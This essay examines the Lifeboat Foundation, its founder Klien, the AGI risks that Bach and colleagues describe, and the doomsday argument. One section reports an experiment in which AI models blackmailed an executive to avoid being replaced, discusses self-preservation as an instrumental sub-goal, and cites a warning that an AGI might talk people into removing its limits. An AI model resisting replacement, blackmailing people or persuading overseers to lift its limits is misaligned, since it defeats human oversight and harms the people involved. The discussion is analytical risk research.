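Bach and colleagues describe three ways in which an AGI could do great harm. Its makers could give it malevolent goals, it could go rogue because it has human-like emotions, or it could cause a disaster while pursuing a goal that sounded benevolent. They consider the last the most important, and give the example of an AGI with the goal of eradicating malaria. People would expect a new drug or a mosquito control programme, but the AGI might eradicate all mammals instead.

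Suppose the AGI scores each plan only by the number of human malaria infections that remain. Drugs and mosquito control might leave a few thousand a year. Killing all mammals would score better, because the parasite would have no people left to infect. The AGI could choose this plan without malice, since the score doesn't count human lives. Its designers could forbid killing, but then it might seal everyone in mosquito-proof rooms, and they would have to forbid that too. Empathy might not help much, since an AGI that felt the pain of malaria patients could be even more eager to end it.

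A second example shows that perfect obedience would not be enough. The authors suggest that if Plato had built a superhuman AGI, he would have told it to create his ideal society, and it would have preserved that society for ever. Humanity would have lost every social advance since his time. The malaria case is a failure to convey what people want, but here the AGI does exactly what Plato wants, and he could be wrong.

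The malaria example is now less convincing than the reasoning behind it, because current chatbots can explain why nobody who wants to end malaria wants to kill all mammals. Bach and colleagues allowed for this when they wrote that an AGI need not be "hyper-literal". But a system can understand what people want and still pursue something else, so better understanding solves only part of the problem.

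They also list dangers from AI that does serve people. Robot companions could make human company unnecessary, causing society and perhaps the population to collapse. They suggest that laws against certain human-like features might prevent this. Armies of robots could strip the Earth of its resources, and people with no need to work could deteriorate. If AIs instead compete with us, they might remove the oxygen from the air because it is bad for robots. Useful and pleasant machines would be enough to cause the problems with companionship and work, which now seem much less like science fiction than the loss of oxygen.

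### Would an AGI try to survive?

In discussing rogue AI, Bach and colleagues dismiss "ruthless self-preservation" as a human trait that designers would have no reason to include. In discussing unintended consequences, they warn that any AGI will tend to develop dangerous sub-goals unless someone prevents it, and the first they name is preserving its own existence. The two passages are compatible if the first is about an instinct and the second about a means to an end, though the difference would hardly matter to people trying to switch the AGI off. An AGI given the goal of eradicating malaria, for example, can't achieve it once switched off, so it has a reason to stay on even if it doesn't fear death.

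Experiments have since made the question less hypothetical. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic gave models from several companies control of the email at a fictional firm. The models read that the firm planned to replace them and that the executive responsible was having an affair, and many threatened to expose him. This looks like the sub-goal that Bach and colleagues predicted. However, some models resorted to blackmail even when told that their replacement would pursue the same goals. A machine that wanted to survive only to complete its task would have had no reason to resist in that case. The models may have picked up something like the human baggage from human writing, without any designer intending it.

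The researchers designed the scenario to leave the models few other options, so the results are weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use, but they are evidence against the claim that rogue behaviour is highly unlikely. Fortune reported that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, told the Wall Street Journal in October 2025 that building machines much smarter than us with "their own preservation goals" would be like creating a competitor to humanity.

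The 2011 blog post, whose writer the Lifeboat Foundation did not name there, went further than AIShield by warning that physical barriers would not be enough, because an AGI might talk people into removing its limits. The writer also thought that people would directly control only the first version of a self-improving AGI, and recommended the care and redundancy of rocket engineering, while admitting that many rockets still fail. Developers have so far had more than one chance, because they have been able to retrain their models and release corrected versions. This may change if AIs take over the work of improving themselves.

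### Which risk should come first?

Bach and colleagues call unintended consequences the most important risk, but conclude that "the main focus today" should be on people who deliberately give an AGI malevolent goals. They argue that Musk and others have reduced the risk of rogue AGI by drawing attention to it, just as worries about the Y2K bug helped prevent a disaster in 2000. Focusing on the smaller risk could make sense if enough people were already working on the bigger one, but Bach and colleagues also complain that "all too little research" has gone into unintended consequences.

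The comparison with Y2K is weak because programmers knew what the bug was, how to fix it and when it would strike, none of which is true of an AGI with the wrong goals. Musk has also become a less reassuring example. Torres reports that Musk recently described spreading superintelligence to the stars as a success for "a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main system and then hands over to it, so the phrase seems to describe humanity as something to be replaced.

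Klien and his foundation's concern about deliberate misuse has held up well, although they expected the misuse to come from a dictatorship or another malevolent owner of an AGI. The requests to Claude about pathogens show that an outsider can try to misuse an ordinary commercial product, even when its makers want to prevent it.

### Still waiting for Friendly AI

In April 2015, the foundation launched Interactive Friendly AI, a chatbot meant to teach the public about the risks and benefits of AI (Lifeboat Foundation, 2015). It complained that most research on Friendly AI "just produces papers", and invited help with anything from flowcharts of questions and answers to complete AI engines. On the project's page, the foundation says it also aims to develop empathy and build datasets to show that a peaceful, cooperative world is better than a violent one.

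The flowcharts now look dated, but the datasets were a reasonable idea, since developers use training examples to shape how their models behave. There is little sign the project got far. Nearly ten years later, the Lifeboat Foundation was still seeking funding for it on a home page with news up to January 2025.

On its current home page, the Lifeboat Foundation still supports MIRI's Friendly AI proposal, probably the design that Yudkowsky set out in *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001. But MIRI now warns that nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe. In 2024 it put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, and in 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

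Much of the Lifeboat Foundation's blog consists of other people's videos and articles. Lifeboat Foundation's *AI Safety Expert* (2026) shares a video about Yudkowsky's fear that humanity will build superintelligent machines and fail to control them, and it even includes the video channel's own disclaimer. Lifeboat Foundation's *Superintelligence* (2024) describes in the first person how Bostrom's book of that name convinced the writer to take the risk very seriously. The text has numbered reference marks but no references, so someone probably copied it from an article elsewhere, and the "I" is unlikely to be Klien. Neither post has his name on it, and they show at most what the foundation thought worth sharing.

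The award to Yampolskiy is a more deliberate choice, but it fits the foundation's programme no better. The Lifeboat Foundation's announcement mentions his prediction of a 99.9 percent chance that AI could lead to human extinction within a hundred years, or about 6.7 percent a year if the risk were constant. The foundation's FAQ still quotes Kurzweil's far more hopeful odds. Honouring Yampolskiy does not commit the foundation to his number, but the title of his 2024 book calls AI "uncontrollable", and if he is right about that, it is hard to see how Friendly AI could be the best solution.

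## Why did Klien call science a religion, and how did others respond?

Klien made his most general argument about technology in *Religion of Science*, an essay published on 13 August 2007 on Pamela Geller's political blog, Atlas Shrugs. He described science as a religion that would soon be able to kill people on a huge scale, and he wanted "self-sustaining colonies in space and elsewhere" so that some people would survive. The essay later embarrassed his foundation, partly because it was on Geller's blog and partly because one passage seemed to admit that the foundation's enthusiasm for science was a disguise.

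### From the altar of science to human sacrifice

Klien had already compared science to religion five years earlier, at the end of his August 2002 interview with Space N Stuff. He said it was obvious that advanced technologies did not suit "our primitive culture", and that he had only recently worked out why so few people worried about it. In his view, non-scientists did not notice the dangers, while "those who worship at the altar of science" expected future advances to cure all the world's problems. This explanation leaves out people who understand the technology but doubt the forecasts, such as Aaronson.

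In 2002, Klien used "religion" to describe the attitude of some scientists and their admirers. By 2007 he was calling science itself a religion, and he thought it would soon have the potential for "mass human sacrifice" because of the law of accelerating returns. But faster progress is not enough to make the world more dangerous, because defences could improve as quickly as weapons. Klien also needed a reason to expect attackers to gain an advantage. The best one available is that a single successful attack could cause extinction, so defences have to work every time.

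The religion scholar Robert Geraci made an argument that resembles Klien's. He found that popular writers on robotics and AI almost all reject the God of Judaism and Christianity, yet borrow those religions' themes of salvation. For example, they promise immortality to people who upload their minds into machines. Geraci's argument concerns a few popular writers, and it would be a stretch to apply it to everyone who works in a laboratory. It also applies awkwardly to Klien, who took the law of accelerating returns from Kurzweil, the best known of those writers, and rejected only the happy ending of Kurzweil's prophecy.

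### The doomsday argument

Klien claimed that no extraterrestrial civilisation "has survived the Religion of Science so far". He then invoked the doomsday argument, which the astrophysicist Brandon Carter proposed in 1983 and John Leslie later championed. The argument is an attempt to estimate how many humans will ever live from the number born so far.

Suppose we number all humans, past and future, in order of birth. Let n be your own number and N the eventual total. If your place in the order is random, the fraction n/N is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. There is therefore a 95 percent chance that n/N is above 0.05, which means that N is less than 20n. Leslie puts the number of births so far at about 60 billion, so there is a 95 percent chance that the total will be below 1.2 trillion. A stable population of 10 billion people who each live for 80 years has 125 million births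 a year, so the remaining 1.14 trillion births would take 9,120 years.

This is much less urgent than Klien's essay. On the same assumptions, the next century would bring 12.5 billion births, and the chance that humanity ends before all of them occur is 12.5/72.5, or about 17 percent. That would be an alarming risk, but the foundation had taken extinction this century for granted on its 2002 home page.

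Leslie preferred a version that starts from the odds a person already gives. Someone might think there is a 1 percent chance that only 120 billion humans will ever live, and a 99 percent chance that 12 trillion will. A random human is a hundred times likelier to be number 60 billion if the total is 120 billion than if it is 12 trillion. This multiplies the odds of an early end by a hundred, raising its probability from 1 percent to just over 50 percent. Someone who began at one in a million would end at only about one in ten thousand. The argument therefore always makes people more pessimistic, but how pessimistic depends on the odds they started with.

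### Is ours the most advanced civilisation we could know about?

Klien concluded from the doomsday argument that Earth must now have the most technologically advanced civilisation that humanity can know about. That does not follow from either version of the argument, because both concern only humans. To say anything about extraterrestrials, one has to treat oneself as a random member of all the civilisations in the universe.

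Klien may have had an argument like this in mind. Suppose a thousand civilisations each die out after 60 billion births, while another survives and has 6 quadrillion. About 99 percent of everyone who ever lives will belong to the survivor, so it would be surprising to be born into any of the others. We do not live in a vast, ancient civilisation, which is some evidence that there are none.

Even so, this reasoning can establish only a probability, and Klien wrote "must". It also concerns the number of people rather than their technology, so it cannot rule out a very advanced civilisation with a small population, such as the residents of a few space stations. It gives little reason to think that we are the most advanced civilisation, because the doomsday argument assumes that we are typical. If a thousand civilisations all die at roughly our level and our place among them is random, the chance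 that we got furthest is only one in a thousand.

A simpler problem with Klien's claim that no other civilisation has survived is that nobody has found any extraterrestrial civilisation, living or dead. They could all have destroyed themselves, but it could equally be that intelligent life hardly ever arises. Observation could test the claim. According to Space N Stuff, the foundation hoped in 2002 to fund SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. A signal from a much older civilisation would have refuted Klien and given us reason to hope, by showing that a civilisation can survive for a long time.

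The doomsday argument is also hard to reconcile with his remedy. *the anti carter basilisk*, an online forum post, cites a 2003 observation by Cirkovic and Milosevic-Zdjelar that successful colonies on other worlds did not seem likely under Carter's argument. In the post's example, ten ships each carry 10,000 people to found a colony, and every colony then sends out ten more ships. By the ninth round, the ships alone would carry 10 trillion people, well above the limit of 1.2 trillion. Anyone who accepts the argument should therefore expect such an expansion to fail or never begin.

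A small colony could last much longer, because the argument limits births rather than years. A station with 1,000 residents and the same 80-year lives would have 12 or 13 births a year, and could last 91 billion years without exceeding the limit. So Klien could consistently use the doomsday argument and still hope to save "at least SOME people". But he had told Space N Stuff that the colonies would eventually repopulate the Earth and other planets, and the argument makes greater success of that kind less likely.

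### Objections to the argument itself

Many philosophers reject the doomsday argument, but they disagree about what is wrong with it. One well-known objection, which Dennis Dieks raised in 1992, uses what is now called the self-indication assumption. If more people will live, there are more chances for you to be one of them, so your existence is evidence for a large total. In the example above, this makes the total of 12 trillion a hundred times more likely, which exactly cancels the shift towards 120 billion and returns the risk to 1 percent. But the assumption also makes your existence strong evidence for an enormously populated universe, which many people find hard to believe.

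The objection may not help if there are other civilisations. In *Apocalypse Now?*, Simpson (2016) reformulated the argument to allow for different arrangements of observers in space, and found that a preference for a larger total number of observers does not affect the estimate of the local number, which is the one that matters to us. Roughly, the larger total could come from many civilisations instead of a long future for ours. This would have suited Klien, who was already thinking about other civilisations, but it would support only his pessimism about humanity, not his claim about Earth's rank.

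It is also unclear what to count. The astrophysicist Richard Gott used years rather than births. Taking our species to be 200,000 years old, he gave it a 95 percent chance of lasting between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years. The upper figure is more than 800 times the 9,120 years that come from counting births, and nothing in the argument settles which is right. Who belongs in the count is unclear too, since our descendants might be so different from us that we should not treat ourselves as a random sample from the whole group.

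The physicist Carlton Caves objected that rules like Gott's ignore what we already know. Gott's rule gives a woman turning fifty a one-in-three chance of living past 150, which nobody would bet on, because we know how long people live. Defenders can reply that the rule is only for cases where we lack such knowledge. But Klien thought he had it. If he was right about engineered viruses and nanotechnology, they were better evidence of danger than anybody's place in the order of births, and the doomsday argument added little to his case.

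### The "Trojan Horse" passage

In the most damaging part of the essay, Klien wrote that he had developed the Lifeboat Foundation "with a Trojan Horse meme that tries to wrap our goals" in those of the Religion of Science. A meme is an idea that spreads from person to person. His example was the mission statement, which began by describing the foundation as "dedicated to encouraging scientific advancements". He hoped this presentation would bring in enough resources for some people to survive "this dangerous religion".

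In 2011, commenters on LessWrong, a forum for people interested in rationality and AI risk, argued about whether Klien had written this. One had found a 2007 article on Geller's blog in which Klien discussed the Religion of Science without mentioning a Trojan horse, and wondered whether Geller had altered Klien's text. The commenter also found it odd that Klien would leave such an incriminating document online for years. Another thought someone would have to be "nuts" to write "TROJAN HORSE" on the side of a Trojan horse.

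Klien probably wrote the passage. Present-day quotations of it cite a copy of Geller's blog archived in January 2008, three years before the argument. Like the rest of the essay, it puts single words in capitals, and it continues a thought he had expressed in 2002. None of this rules out the possibility that an editor wrote or changed part of it.

If Klien did write the passage, he may have been confessing that the foundation secretly opposed science, or he may have been explaining, recklessly, how he marketed safety to people who liked technology. The second reading fits his record better, since he hoped cryonics would save his life and wanted nanomachines to maintain his space station. But people who had joined because of the mission statement could still feel misled, since he was telling a political blog's readers that the statement's opening words were marketing. The passage is also a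 reason for caution about the foundation's unsigned texts, where praise of science may have been meant to win over scientists.

### Klien and other transhumanists

In many ways Klien was a conventional transhumanist. *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030* (Hughes, 2012) describes the Extropians, the libertarian transhumanists to whom Dickey sent the foundation's home page, as especially enthusiastic about nanotechnology. They hoped it would let them live indefinitely and move their minds into new bodies, and they blamed government regulation for slow progress. Klien shared their libertarian background and their hopes of a longer life. When Space N Stuff asked what would happen to people who died on an ark, he suggested cremation or a launch into the sun, but also cryonic suspension.

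Klien differed in how little he trusted technology to repair its own damage. *The Lifeboat Viewpoint*, a post on the life-extension blog Fight Aging!, argues the opposite. The blogger was answering someone who wanted to deal with existential risk before ageing, and who recommended cryonics for people who could not wait. The blogger replied that people have historically organised against such threats as they became apparent, and that overreaction was the bigger problem. He or she counted the Lifeboat Foundation as part of this healthy response. The argument is reasonable for dangers that give some warning, such as a series of small attacks, but it is much weaker for the case that worried Klien, a weapon that could kill everyone the first time someone used it.

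Others besides Klien were pessimistic. Joy and Bostrom had published their warnings years before the essay, and Hughes mentions the computer scientist Hugo de Garis, who expected something like the runaway robots of the *Terminator* films. Hughes thinks most people who expected a singularity were less anxious than de Garis, but also less cheerful than Kurzweil about what it would mean for the average person. He says most expected that they and other well-connected technologists would be among the lucky ones who merged with a superior intelligence.

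Klien's hope of saving "at least SOME people" resembles this in accepting that most of humanity may be lost. But his survivors would remain ordinary humans, and a one-dollar lottery ticket could get them aboard his ark. Hughes compares the singularity to religious stories in which a chosen few escape the end of the world. A critic could say the same of Klien's ark, which makes his complaint about other people's religion look a little one-sided.

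### Loosemore's attack and the replies

In 2011 the AI researcher Richard Loosemore published a long attack on Klien and the foundation. He alleged that Klien had hidden political motives and was hostile to science, citing the "Trojan Horse" passage as evidence. He also pointed to Klien's links with Geller, whom the foundation had accepted as a member. The Southern Poverty Law Center's profile *Pamela Geller* describes her as the most visible figurehead of the anti-Muslim movement in the United States.

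Readers on LessWrong were divided. One distrusted the article because Loosemore had called the Southern Poverty Law Center, which the reader considered ideological, the "gold standard" for classifying hate groups. Another answered that the rest of the article was convincing without it. A third accused people of confusing Klien with his foundation, and someone replied that Klien was its founder and president. One commenter strongly disliked both Klien and Geller but saw no real anti-science agenda.

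Harry Bentham, a columnist for Beliefnet who sat on the foundation's futurist board, later responded to a blog post that called on members to resign. He strongly protested against Geller's membership, which he thought destroyed any claim the foundation had to be progressive. He also wrote that the foundation had produced no useful research, and that much of what it published about existential risk resembled "works of neoconservative fiction". But he was not ready to leave, because he had made some useful contacts through the foundation and thought it was entitled to its own views.

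Loosemore's charge that the foundation achieved little has more support than his charge about motives. He called the foundation "spectacularly ineffectual" and said it did little except raise money and give Klien a high profile. One LessWrong reader, who was not worried about secret motives, shared the concern about ineffectiveness and found the tone of Klien's essay too self-indulgent and melodramatic to attract effective allies.

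At about the same time, the journalist Ashlee Vance reported in *Guardians of the Apocalypse* (2011) that the foundation had raised over $500,000 in total, most of which went to "supporting conferences and publishing papers", and that it was unclear how far any of its projects had got. A year earlier, one of its advisers, the writer Sonia Arrison, had described it to him as "basically a Website, that raises money for various things".

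The foundation's tax filings show a similar size but different spending. In 2010 it received about $36,000 in donations and paid about $25,000 of this to contractors, while spending around $100 on printing. It listed $4,000 of website design and $600 of educational videos among its accomplishments. In 2011 it had revenue of $50,200 and paid Klien $29,800. Vance's description may better fit the earlier years, when the filings showed more spending on publications.

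At the 60 hours a week listed in the 2010 filing, Klien's pay for 2011 comes to less than ten dollars an hour. The foundation's funds fell far short of its plans, since BioShield alone was supposed to cost $100 billion. The foundation later published *Visions of the Future*, an anthology of futurist writing and science fiction, and in 2018 it paid to fly classroom experiments on a high-altitude glider. These are respectable projects for a small charity, but they did not bring a working shield or a space colony any closer.

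The Lifeboat Foundation was much better at recruiting. In its biography of Klien, it credits his leadership with expanding its boards to more than 3,000 scientists, futurists and public figures, including five Nobel laureates. It is hard to know what their membership means. Bentham, who was on one of the boards and had been in contact with Klien, wrote that he did not know much about him and did not care.
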